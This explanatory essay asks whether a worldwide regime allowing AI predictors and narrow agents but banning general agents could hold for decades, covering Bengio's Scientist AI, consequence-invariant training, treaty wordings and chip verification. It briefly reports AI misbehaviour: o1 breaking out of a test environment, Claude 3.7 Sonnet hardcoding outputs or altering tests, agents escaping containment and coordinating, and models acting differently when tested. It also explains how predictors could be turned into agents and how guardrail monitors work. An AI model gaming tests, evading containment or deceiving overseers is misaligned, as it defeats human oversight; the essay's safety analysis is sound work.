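# Could the World Do Without General AI Agents for Decades?

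## What a world with AI predictors and no general agents would look like

A predictor-only regime is a hypothetical worldwide arrangement in which countries would permit AI that answers questions and AI that acts within a single trade, but forgo AI that acts on its own across most of what people do. The idea grows out of work by Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of modern neural-network research. He and his colleagues think a machine can understand the world very well without having goals in it. If they are right, and if understanding is most of what people need from AI, the world might be able to avoid building general agents, the more dangerous kind. Whether it could do so for decades depends at least as much on treaties, chips, armies and money as on computer science.

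### Models, predictors and agents

A model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The software that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard is a small model, and its weights make "you" a likelier suggestion than "table" after the word "thank". Training means adjusting the weights. The developer runs the keyboard model on millions of sentences with a word hidden, and after each guess a procedure changes the weights so that the right word would have scored a little higher. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the whole model, without paying to train it again.

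Computing power is the amount of arithmetic a machine can do in a given time. A games console has far more of it than a pocket calculator, and a data centre full of specialised chips has far more than a console. Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5.

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities or explanations and is not trained to bring about outcomes in the world. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, gives an example in which someone enters the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the system returns a probability of 0.05. The system takes no further action, and the person decides alone whether to plan a picnic.

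A narrow agent acts on its own, but only within one limited domain. A self-driving car can steer and brake, for example, but it cannot file a tax return. A general agent plans and acts on its own towards goals across most kinds of task that people do. It could arrange a family holiday by comparing flights, paying for them, writing to the hotel about a cot and rebooking if the airline cancels. The same system could also repair a company's accounting software.

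A world with only AI predictors would need a system at its centre that was trained differently from today's chatbots. Chatbots resemble predictors because they answer questions, but switching off their tools would not be enough to make them predictors. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages of training. Developers first train a model to imitate what people have written. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to reward it for correct reasoning, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaviour that human raters approve of. Rewarding approval trains the model towards the outcome of pleasing the rater, and flattery is a familiar result.

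### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposes a design for such a system, called Scientist AI. The paper defines an agent as something that combines intelligence, affordances (the range of things it is able to do) and goal-directedness (a preference for one state of the world over another). A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues hold that people can lose control of an AI in the ways they fear only if it has all three, so removing one should be enough. Because agency comes in degrees, they restrict both affordances and goal-directedness. Scientist AI can only report probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it with no preference about what follows from them.

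One of the design's two parts is a world model, which takes in observations and generates theories that would explain them in terms of causes and effects. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and can be stated briefly. Each additional bit of description halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. This penalty should also help with safety. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down than a plain theory that fits the data equally well, so it should get less weight, although Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

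The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over all the theories in proportion to their weights. Suppose two theories fit the evidence on a new solvent equally well, but one implies that the solvent is poisonous and the other that it is harmless. A system that relies on a single theory may report with full confidence that the solvent is harmless, whereas the inference machine would put the chance of poison at about one half. The machine also keeps no memory between questions, so the same question gets the same answer each time.

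Bengio and colleagues name three uses for an AI predictor. First, it could serve as a research tool. It proposes competing theories and picks the experiments most likely to distinguish them, people run the experiments, and the results go into the next round. Second, it could serve as a guardrail on agents. It estimates the probability that an action proposed by another AI would do harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and the surrounding software blocks the action if that probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which is a demanding condition if agents keep improving. Third, it could help people design safer AI, including by helping them find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent at all. An untrusted agent is poorly suited to this work because it might propose code with back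 doors that nobody can detect.

Of these uses, only the research tool fits easily in a predictor-only world. The guardrail would still be useful there for narrow agents such as self-driving cars, but its main purpose is to guard general agents. The design work may lead to a safer version of the general agents that the regime forbids.

People would still use a good deal of AI in ordinary life under the regime. A chemist could ask for theories and a ranked list of experiments, and a laboratory robot, as a narrow agent, could run them. A doctor could ask how likely each diagnosis is and why. Self-driving cars would stay on the road. But nobody could leave a machine to do a whole job unsupervised, such as running a purchasing department for a month, so a person would have to read the forecasts and place the orders.

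The AI predictor at the center of this world does not exist yet. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories from single domains, which were short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems to handle. LawZero is still building the predictor. Bengio launched the organization in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

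### The safety case of July 2026

The 2025 proposal contains no equations. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous aims of its own. It addresses an old worry that a system might pursue accuracy as a goal and change the world to fit its forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the match.

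Before training, a sorting step separates the direct measurements, program outputs and proofs in the data from claims that people made. A newspaper's claim enters the dataset as the fact that the newspaper made it, and the predictor estimates whether the claim is true. This is meant to teach the system to explain human writing, including the ambitions and lies in it, instead of imitating it.

The other part is consequence invariance, which means that nothing that happens because of a predictor's answer may affect that predictor's training. Developers fix the dataset in advance and score the predictor only on what that dataset supports. They may not choose between two saved versions based on which did better after release. They may still ask the predictor about consequences, such as whether publishing a forecast would set off a bank run. If the bank run then happens, the record of it can go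 into a larger dataset for a later training run, as one more observation.

The exact definition uses symmetry. When the past gives no reason to tell certain possible futures apart, a consequence-invariant predictor gives matching answers if those futures are swapped. Bengio and colleagues work through the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line, where the predictor's published forecasts influence each step. Such a predictor cannot steer the marker from both sides to a chosen spot on the right, because by symmetry it would also have to steer it to the matching spot on the left. It could still hold the marker at the centre, which stays in place when left and right are swapped, and they acknowledge that gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

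The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, also checks each answer before releasing it. It compares the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released with the chance if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and the estimated chance that releasing this figure leads to harm is 30%, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

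The main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind this check. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers stray from the ideal ones, meaning the probabilities that faultless reasoning would draw from the dataset and the starting assumptions. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then

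probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof takes only a few lines, because a bound that holds in each band also holds for all of them together. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, which the theorem does not show. The case for a small R is that great harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 of them is 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the errors may well not be independent. A predictor that misreads one manipulative reply may misread every reply like it, which would make the true share far larger. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training does not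 reward consequences, so it has no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors. Nobody can compute either number in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not establish it.

The argument also requires that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions. Withholding an answer must be safe, and in some emergencies it isn't. The ideal predictor itself must remain safe behind the guardrail over a long run of answers, because many answers that are harmless individually could add up to harm. The argument also depends a good deal on sorting the data, which so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

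The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of a predictor. LawZero (2026) repeated most of these exclusions in its press release and described the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. For a worldwide regime, the exclusion of agents built on predictors matters most, because even a perfectly honest predictor can become the core of an agent once a scaffold repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out the reply. Inspectors would also face a difficulty, because consequence invariance is a property of how the training went, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to certify from a system's answers alone.

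### What the proposal claims about a ban

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that others may develop general agents despite the risks, and that they therefore designed Scientist AI to work as a guardrail too. They did not claim that a permanent worldwide ban on such agents would hold. They hoped that if people could get many of AI's benefits safely, governments might find it easier to agree on global rules against the most acute dangers, but they did not estimate how much easier, or for how long.

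Bengio and colleagues warned that a hostile actor might turn a predictor into a dangerous agent, or exploit an uncontrolled one as a geopolitical threat, and that regulations and treaties "can reduce these risks but cannot remove them entirely". They concluded that humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. LawZero said in 2026 that its current research includes extending the predictor towards agents. A lasting regime of predictors without general agents is therefore an extrapolation from this work, and somewhat at odds with its current direction.

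### A regime, a pause and a halt

In public debate, people often confuse three different policies. A predictor-only regime bans general agents indefinitely but allows work on predictors and narrow agents to continue. A time-limited pause stops development until a set date or until some condition is met, after which general agents may be allowed again. A halt to all frontier AI stops work on more capable systems of every kind, including predictors.

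Under the regime, a company could train a very large predictor for drug discovery, subject to inspection. A halt would forbid the training run, and a pause on all large training runs would delay it.

Bengio has recently called for something closer to a pause or a halt than to a regime of AI predictors without general agents. In the CBS News interview *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said it was urgent to stop advancing towards more capable systems that developers are not sure how to control, and he pointed to the computing power used to train the next generation. He left open how best to slow down and what kind of oversight would be right. He also said that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because he now thinks things could go wrong sooner than he had expected.

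Studies of pauses and halts are indirect evidence about a predictor-only regime, and their findings may not carry over. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know whether a large training run is taking place, but under a predictor-only regime they also need to know what the run is producing. A pause might have to survive one or two elections in the countries that sign it, and a lasting regime many more. A predictor-only regime also leaves better and better predictors in circulation, so breakout, a secret or open move to build general agents while others keep to the rules, may take less further work every year. Studies of pauses and halts therefore probably understate how hard it would be to prevent breakout under a predictor-only regime.

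### The starting point and the thirty-year test

General agents are already on sale in late 2026. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering the public a version of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on the model's refusals and on vetting to keep ordinary users from accessing such abilities. Newer models have followed. By September, Bengio was writing about agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

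If governments banned general agents now, they would have to withdraw a technology already in use. Customers would lose a service they pay for, companies would lose the revenue, and the weights of existing agents would remain on disks after the law changed. But governments could cite the incidents of 2026 as evidence of the dangers.

For every part of the question, such a regime counts as lasting if, for about thirty years, no actor fields a general agent strong enough to give that actor a decisive advantage or to escape control. An actor can be a state, a company, a criminal group or one person. A decisive advantage is one that the rest of the world can no longer effectively resist. An agent escapes control when the people responsible for it can no longer stop or correct it, so an agent does not count if it gets out of a test environment and its developers then shut it down.

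The test is more lenient than the rule. The rule forbids every general agent, even a holiday planner on someone's laptop, but a regime with constant petty violations could still pass the test as long as nothing powerful came of them. A regime would fail if everyone obeyed the rule for twelve years and then a single army deployed an agent that nobody could counter. It would also fail if its members agreed in year fifteen that researchers had made powerful agents safe and then built them, even if that decision turned out to be a good one.

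## Writing the rule: where a predictor ends and an agent begins

A ban on general agents has to be clear enough that companies know which systems they may build and inspectors know what to look for. Inspectors can't directly observe a system's goals, so a rule against "AI with goals of its own" would be nearly useless in practice. Agency also comes in degrees, so any rule has to draw a line between systems that differ only slightly. Drafters could base the rule on something easier to examine than goals, such as how developers trained the system, whether it keeps a memory, how people use it, or how much it can do overall.

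### The training rule

A training rule would forbid developers from rewarding a system for what happens in the world. Of the options, this is the closest to the Scientist AI proposal, whose consequence-invariant training already excludes such rewards. An inspector would need to read the training code, confirm that the developer fixed the dataset before the run began, and check how the developer chose between saved versions, because testing the finished system would not be enough to show compliance.

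Drafters would have to decide whether the rule covers simulated outcomes. If it covered only real ones, someone could still train an agent for millions of rounds in a simulated office, where it answers simulated emails and spends simulated money. Extending the rule to simulated outcomes would prevent this, but it would also forbid a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues asked whether Scientist AI might resemble an agent in a simulation, since it learns partly from data its own world model generates. They thought it did not, because it gets no explicit reward, considers many theories instead of settling on one best policy, and answers all kinds of questions, including ones unrelated to reaching a goal. An inspector could search the code for a reward, but the other two differences would be harder to judge.

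Some permitted training resembles forbidden training. The dataset for Scientist AI may include the results of running programs, so a predictor can learn from a record of a program crashing. But rewarding the model for writing a program that doesn't crash would break the rule. In both cases the developer runs programs and adjusts weights according to the results, so the inspector has to work out whether the model is learning to predict the results or to produce them.

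A stricter rule might forbid training any preference into a system, but that would also ban harmless systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. Under such a rule, a hospital would break the treaty by training a scan reader to treat a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm.

The training rule's worst fault is that it permits agents that learned by imitation, because no one rewarded them for outcomes. Under the 2025 paper's definition, a language model trained only to match the patterns of human text is not goal-directed. A scaffold can still use the model to pursue a goal by stating the goal in the input, because the model then writes roughly what a person with that goal would write.

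The rule also has a commercial loophole. A company could sell two predictors, withdraw the one customers like less, and build the next version from the one they prefer. The code would contain no reward, but the company would have selected a predictor for its effects on people. To catch this, inspectors would have to look at business decisions as well as software.

### The memory rule

A memory rule would require a system to start afresh with every question, as Scientist AI does. An agent, by contrast, normally carries its goals, a description of itself, and a picture of its situation from one moment to the next, updating that picture with new observations. Bengio and colleagues argue that having a goal requires such a lasting state, because the system must keep track of which outcome it has chosen.

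An inspector could test for memory by asking a question on Monday, letting thousands of other people use the system, and asking the same question on Friday. The answers should match. In the 2026 design, the predictor can average over a small random sample of explanations, so she would need to fix the random numbers or tolerate small differences. She would also check that the software clears its working memory after each answer. None of this requires the developer's training records, so it is far easier than the inspection needed for the training rule.

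A memory rule is also easy to evade, because software outside the model can store the memory and include it in each prompt. Most chatbots already run on models that retain nothing between calls, and the surrounding software resends the whole conversation each time. An agent can likewise store its notes in a text file. A rule that applied only to the model would therefore permit almost every agent now on sale.

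Applying the rule to the whole system causes the opposite problem. It would forbid a medical predictor that keeps a patient's allergies on file. It would also forbid a self-driving car, which has to remember for a few seconds that a cyclist has gone behind a parked van.

Even a system with no memory anywhere could learn something about its situation from clues in the question it is asked. Bengio and colleagues suggest omitting references to the AI from the question, or stipulating that the AI has no connection to the world. A careful laboratory could follow that advice, but an inspector could hardly enforce it on millions of users.

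### The supervision rule

A supervision rule would forbid scaffolds from acting without a person's approval. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch and a predictor forecasts what the patch would do. Under the rule, an engineer could read the forecast and install the patch, but the scaffold could not install it alone.

An inspector would check what the software is permitted to do, such as which accounts it can spend from and which machines it can change, and would read the log of approvals. If one clerk had approved 4,000 actions an hour, more than one every second, the inspector would conclude that the clerk was not really supervising the software.

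The rule needs a definition of acting, because even the plainest version of Scientist AI has a scaffold that withholds dangerous-looking answers without human approval. Bengio and colleagues' full design goes further, placing any agency the system needs in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" and using the predictor to check what that code does. Drafters could list the steps that software may take alone, such as withholding an answer, doing arithmetic or searching a fixed library. Searching the live web is harder to classify, because a request to a website can also place an order or send a message.

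The supervision rule would forbid a greenhouse controller that opens the vents when a predictor forecasts a warm afternoon. But it would let a company train a highly capable general agent, run it in-house with a person clicking "approve", and remove that person whenever the company decided to stop complying. It also wouldn't address people who follow all the advice an AI gives them. The larger problem is that a scaffold may be a script no longer than a short story, which people can run on rented computers anywhere. Inspectors can count large data centres but have no comparable way to count these scripts.

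### The combination rule

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes judging a system by what it can do overall. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples that lack at least one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Aguirre would permit "smart and general passive 'oracles'", though he expects systems with two of the properties to need a good deal of management. To support this rule, he proposes caps on computing power, which is a rough proxy for capability.

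Under this rule, an inspector gives the system tasks from many trades, compares its work with that of human experts, and measures how long it can work without help. He ignores how developers trained the system and where it stores its notes, so a company can't avoid the rule by changing its methods. But he needs a threshold for each of breadth, skill and independence, and people have not agreed on any of them.

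He also needs to know whether to test the system as it stands or as someone could modify it. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Without the second condition, a predictor of superhuman ability would count as passive even though its owner could put a scaffold around it the next day. But that condition may well ban Scientist AI at full strength, the system that a predictor-only regime is supposed to make available.

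A combination rule could also miss bundles of narrow agents. A firm might run one agent for payroll, another for contracts and thirty more for other jobs, with a simple program passing work between them. The bundle would be general even though none of its parts were. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might also collude.

Aguirre accepts composite systems only if the whole system stays strictly controllable. People must make the important decisions, and any part that runs autonomously must come with a justified numerical estimate of its chance of going wrong. He hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide such guarantees, but notes that it works today only for quite short programs and simple properties. An inspector would have to judge the whole system, and few sizable ones could meet that standard now.

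### Five cases

Five systems show where the rules give different results: two predictors, two narrow agents, and one that is hard to classify. The simplest predictor only answers questions. Another proposes experiments, and it is harder to classify than it looks because choosing an experiment resembles pursuing a goal.

Bengio and colleagues would have the system favour experiments that are likely to tell theories apart. The standard measure for one experiment is

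expected information = average of log₂ [ P(result given the theory) ÷ P(result) ]

where the average runs over the theories, according to their weights, and over the results each one predicts. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one predicts that a liquid will turn blue and the other that it will turn red, then whichever theory is right, it gave the result a probability of 1 where the mixture of theories gave it 1/2. The ratio is 2, and the experiment is worth one bit. If both theories predict blue, the ratio is 1 and the experiment is worth nothing.

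Developers would train this part on imagined experiments. They would draw an experiment and a theory, then let the system generate a result as if the theory were true. The code contains something that looks like a reward, so the training rule permits the system only if the inspector accepts that the reward depends on imagined results. Rewarding the system for discoveries in a real laboratory would break the rule, because it might learn to tamper with the instruments.

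The table applies each rule by itself, without exemptions, and applies the memory rule to the model alone.

| System | Training rule | Memory rule | Supervision rule | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that answers questions | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits, unless easy conversion counts |
| Predictor that proposes experiments | Permits if the reward uses only imagined results | Permits, since users can resend past results | Permits while people run the experiments | Permits, unless easy conversion counts |
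| Coding assistant that runs its own tests | Forbids if developers rewarded it for passing tests | Permits if the scaffold keeps the notes | Forbids, unless a sealed test environment is exempt | Unclear, because code can do most things |
| Self-driving car | Forbids if it learned by trial and error | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Predictor whose searches separate, auditable code runs | Permits | Permits | Permits if searching is on the approved list | Depends on whether inspectors judge the predictor or the whole |

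The regime is meant to permit self-driving cars, but only the combination rule reliably does so. The other rules need an exemption for narrow agents, which requires defining "narrow". Drafters therefore still need a measure of generality, whichever rule they choose.

The coding assistant is the hardest case because programming seems like a single trade, yet a program can send money, run a factory or train another AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two examples of coding systems that went beyond their instructions. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests. Rewarding models for passing tests would explain that behaviour, so these examples support the way the training rule classifies the assistant. A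 regime could keep the assistant by letting it write code and run tests in a sealed environment while a person releases the result, though o1's behaviour suggests that inspectors would also need to check the seal.

For the predictor with separate search code, a good rule would permit searches that the code specifies in advance and require a licence for the rest. If the code sends five fixed searches to a medical library and then stops, an auditor can see everything it will do by reading it. If the predictor instead writes the search terms, reads the results and writes new terms until it determines that no more searches are needed, the code is just as short and readable, but it no longer shows the auditor what the system will look for.

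### Why the step to an agent is short

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query, so that it could update what it knows from one call to the next. They want to avoid this, at least when they use the system as a pure predictor.

Turning a predictor into an agent is a short step because the predictor already has intelligence, the one ingredient of the three that takes a vast training run. Ordinary software can supply the means of acting, since many banks, shops and email services already accept instructions from programs. The goal can come from the wording of the question, such as "What would a competent person with this aim do next?" That is a factual question about a hypothetical person, and an honest predictor will answer it honestly. Repeating the question at each step keeps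 the aim in place.

The predictor doesn't have to change for the system to become an agent, because the goal belongs to the loop as a whole. An inspector who examined only the predictor would find nothing wrong.

People could also turn a predictor into an agent without meaning to, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital might begin by using software to forecast how many beds it will need. A manager connects the forecasts to supply orders, then to the staff rota, and later asks the software which changes would shorten waiting times and lets it make them. Each connection saves somebody work, and the software becomes an agent without any obvious date when it happened.

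A predictor that only scores statements still lacks a source of ideas. If a task has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10 to the power of 20 possible plans, far too many to score separately. A component that suggests promising plans removes most of that work. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a design in which a generator makes such suggestions and a neutral estimator checks them. Scientists would want the generator, because a system that can only score other people's theories is much less useful to them. But adding a generator also brings the predictor closer to an agent, so a regime might reasonably license generators more strictly than estimators.

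### What the step would cost

The cost of conversion depends on how much extra training the agent needs. Suppose that, in a finished agent, a share s of all the computing power used in training went into making it act well, and that a predictor could replace everything else. Then

extra training needed = predictor's training × s ÷ (1 − s)

If s were 10%, someone who already had the predictor could convert it with only another 11% of the computing power used to train it. If s were 50%, they would need as much again. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. The share matters to inspectors because a large one would give them another big training run to look for, while a conversion that took little computing power would be easy to hide.

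A scaffold can also improve results with no further training. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes the task without a mistake about 36% of the time. If the scaffold checks each step and catches half of the errors, the success rate rises to about 60% with the same weights. To measure this effect, testers have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the scaffold. Comparing an old agent with a new one doesn't isolate the effect, because the models differ too. *If Anyone Builds It* cites data from the measuring organization METR showing steady growth in the length of task that AI can complete. This is weak evidence about scaffolds, because it shows how fast agents are improving but not how much each cause contributed.

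Even good measurements from language models would apply only partly to Scientist AI. A language model is first trained to continue text, including countless accounts of people doing things, and agent training can build on that. Scientist AI would learn to explain such accounts instead of continuing them, so it might need more agent training than a language model would, or a better scaffold, before it acted well.

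On the other hand, Scientist AI should be better than a language model at forecasting what an action will lead to, and it should know when it is unsure. Both skills are valuable in an agent, and might let a converted Scientist AI learn a task in fewer trials. Nobody has built one at scale, so nobody knows whether this advantage outweighs the drawbacks. If language models are easy to convert into agents, then easy conversion is possible for at least one kind of capable model, and a cautious drafter would assume it for predictors as well. Finding that language models are hard to convert would be less reassuring, since Scientist AI might be easier.

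### Could a tool propose its own conversion?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher known for his work on question-answering AI, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might itself suggest being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal. The plan has to be realistic and make the most effective use of only the resources the person has, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be more useful than all the others. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the AI, the better this plan becomes.

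The plan might not be easy to recognize. Armstrong notes that it could be a long and complicated plan that creates an agent as a side effect, or one that copies the AI's software into another design. It could also lead people to consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends.

Readers of Armstrong's post replied that a tool is passive, so if someone tells it to do one limited thing and stop, it stops, much as a map program that gives directions to Tunbridge Wells doesn't try to send the driver on to Timbuktu. The answer was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still be to build an agent.

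A deeper objection is that a system able to propose its own conversion into an agent must already be one, because it would have to want something. This objection works against Armstrong's claim that the tool would be motivated to bring about the conversion and might hide this aim, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. The claim depends on the tool having preferences, since a system without them would have no reason to hide anything.

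But the rest of the argument doesn't require the program to want anything. A program that ranks plans by how well they would work will put "build an agent" first if that plan would work best, just as a program that sorts houses by price will put the cheapest first. The conclusion follows from the question and from what agents can do.

A pure predictor is somewhat safer than Armstrong's tool because it estimates the chance that a given plan will succeed instead of searching for plans. But a user who submits a thousand plans and picks the highest-scoring one has done the search himself, and gets the same result. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even where developers gave no reward. A plan may score highly because it exploits a loophole in the safety instructions.

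The regime could add "helps to create a general agent" to the harms that the scaffold checks for. This would stop the obvious cases, but it would be less effective against a plan to reorganize a ministry around the predictor's advice, because such a plan might well look like good administration in the forecast.

The If Anyone Builds It page objects more broadly to any line between tools and agents, arguing that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants that. If this held for every kind of training, a predictor would become an agent as it improved, and no wording of the rule could prevent it. But the page's examples come from language models like o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers had rewarded them for completing tasks. These examples are good evidence against calling today's chatbots tools, but they provide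 little evidence about systems whose training never rewards an outcome. Only experiments with large predictors could show whether such systems also become more agent-like as they improve.

### The planning overhang

Even if predictors never become agents, they could make later agents more dangerous. People who worried about AI once expected the first goal-seeking machines to plan badly and misunderstand the world, and their early failures would give everyone time to prepare. But if excellent forecasting and planning systems already exist, a new agent can use them to become formidable almost at once. This is the planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which a stock of computers already exists when someone writes the right program.

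Better planning tools may also help agents more than they help people, at least for a while. When a tool improves from somewhat below human level to human level, people gain little because they can already plan that well, while an agent that could not plan at all gains a great deal. Above human level, both benefit.

Someone who finds this convincing might conclude that the world should build agents early and hold predictors back, so that the first agents are weak. That is the opposite of a predictor-only regime. It makes sense if general agents are coming anyway, but it is bad advice if a ban can hold, because it creates the danger that the ban would prevent.

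The claim depends on some conditions that the regime could influence. A new agent must have access to a strong predictor, and a service that checks its users and refuses suspicious series of questions would be less useful to it than a stolen copy. Lack of knowledge must also be what limits the agent, because even with perfect advice it may still fumble a negotiation or a laboratory procedure. Defenders would have predictors too, which might help them find the agent's weaknesses faster.

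These points weaken the claim but don't refute it. Every improvement in predictors gives someone who steals one a better starting point for building an agent, and none of the wordings above changes that. The training rule, for example, would permit a predictor of any strength if its developers trained it properly.

### Choosing a wording

The memory rule is the easiest to check but also the easiest to evade. An inspector can test a running system in a week without seeing how its developers made it. The training rule is harder to check but more useful, provided inspectors have the code, the data and the records from the start of the run. It blocks the main way developers now produce agents, though it still permits an imitation-trained model with a scaffold. The supervision rule forbids the right thing, but to enforce it inspectors would have to find violations on any computer in the world.

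The combination rule is the hardest to get round, provided that inspectors judge whole systems and count what someone could easily turn them into. Drafters could make "easily" measurable by giving inspectors the system's weights, a fixed amount of computing power and a few weeks to try to build a general agent from it. If they succeeded, the rule would cover the system. This test would require a small number of trusted people, working in a very secure place, to do what the treaty forbids to everyone else. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, as Bengio and colleagues note, and an inspector couldn't assume at the outset that the system was an honest predictor.

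The most useful predictors would probably fail this test. A treaty that used the test would have to license them, with the training rule and the memory rule as conditions, and keep their weights in guarded facilities where there are few enough scaffolds to inspect. A company could then sell a powerful predictor's answers to anyone but could not hand over the predictor itself.

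## Counting chips and checking what they compute

Inspectors can guard a predictor's weights and read its training records only if they know where the powerful computers are. Most plans for verifying AI agreements therefore start with hardware. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, whereas a program fits on a memory stick. The Scientific Advisory Board of the UN (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier developers need it.

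Governments first declare their data centres. An inspector then traces chips from the factory to those sites, confirms that the sites run what their owners claim, and finally looks for undeclared sites. Two groups have planned this work in detail, but neither was planning for a predictor-only regime, so their designs are indirect evidence about one.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty's central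 rules would limit the size of training runs.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, consent of US and Chinese inspectors at the site, approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless the technical body grants an exemption | Over two years |
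| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Over ten weeks |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for comparing others. The times in the table follow from

days needed = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 86,400)

where 10^15 is roughly the number of operations per second that one H100 delivers during training, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared site. Someone training in secret on the largest undeclared cluster would reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the main limit.

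Many existing models are over that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They see no political will for it yet and suggest building up to it in stages. Their confidence comes from reasoning about chips and from arms-control precedents, since nobody has tried the system as a whole.

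Unlike a predictor-only regime, the draft would let companies keep running today's agents but forbid them to train a very large new predictor. Negotiators could permit the predictor under an existing clause that lets the technical body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. To remove agents already in service, they would need new rules on the use of existing models.

### The design of Plan A

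The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* online on 9 July 2026 and has kept revising it since, according to Timewell (2026). The group presents its year-by-year story, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres called whitesites, which each side's auditors could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and think the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

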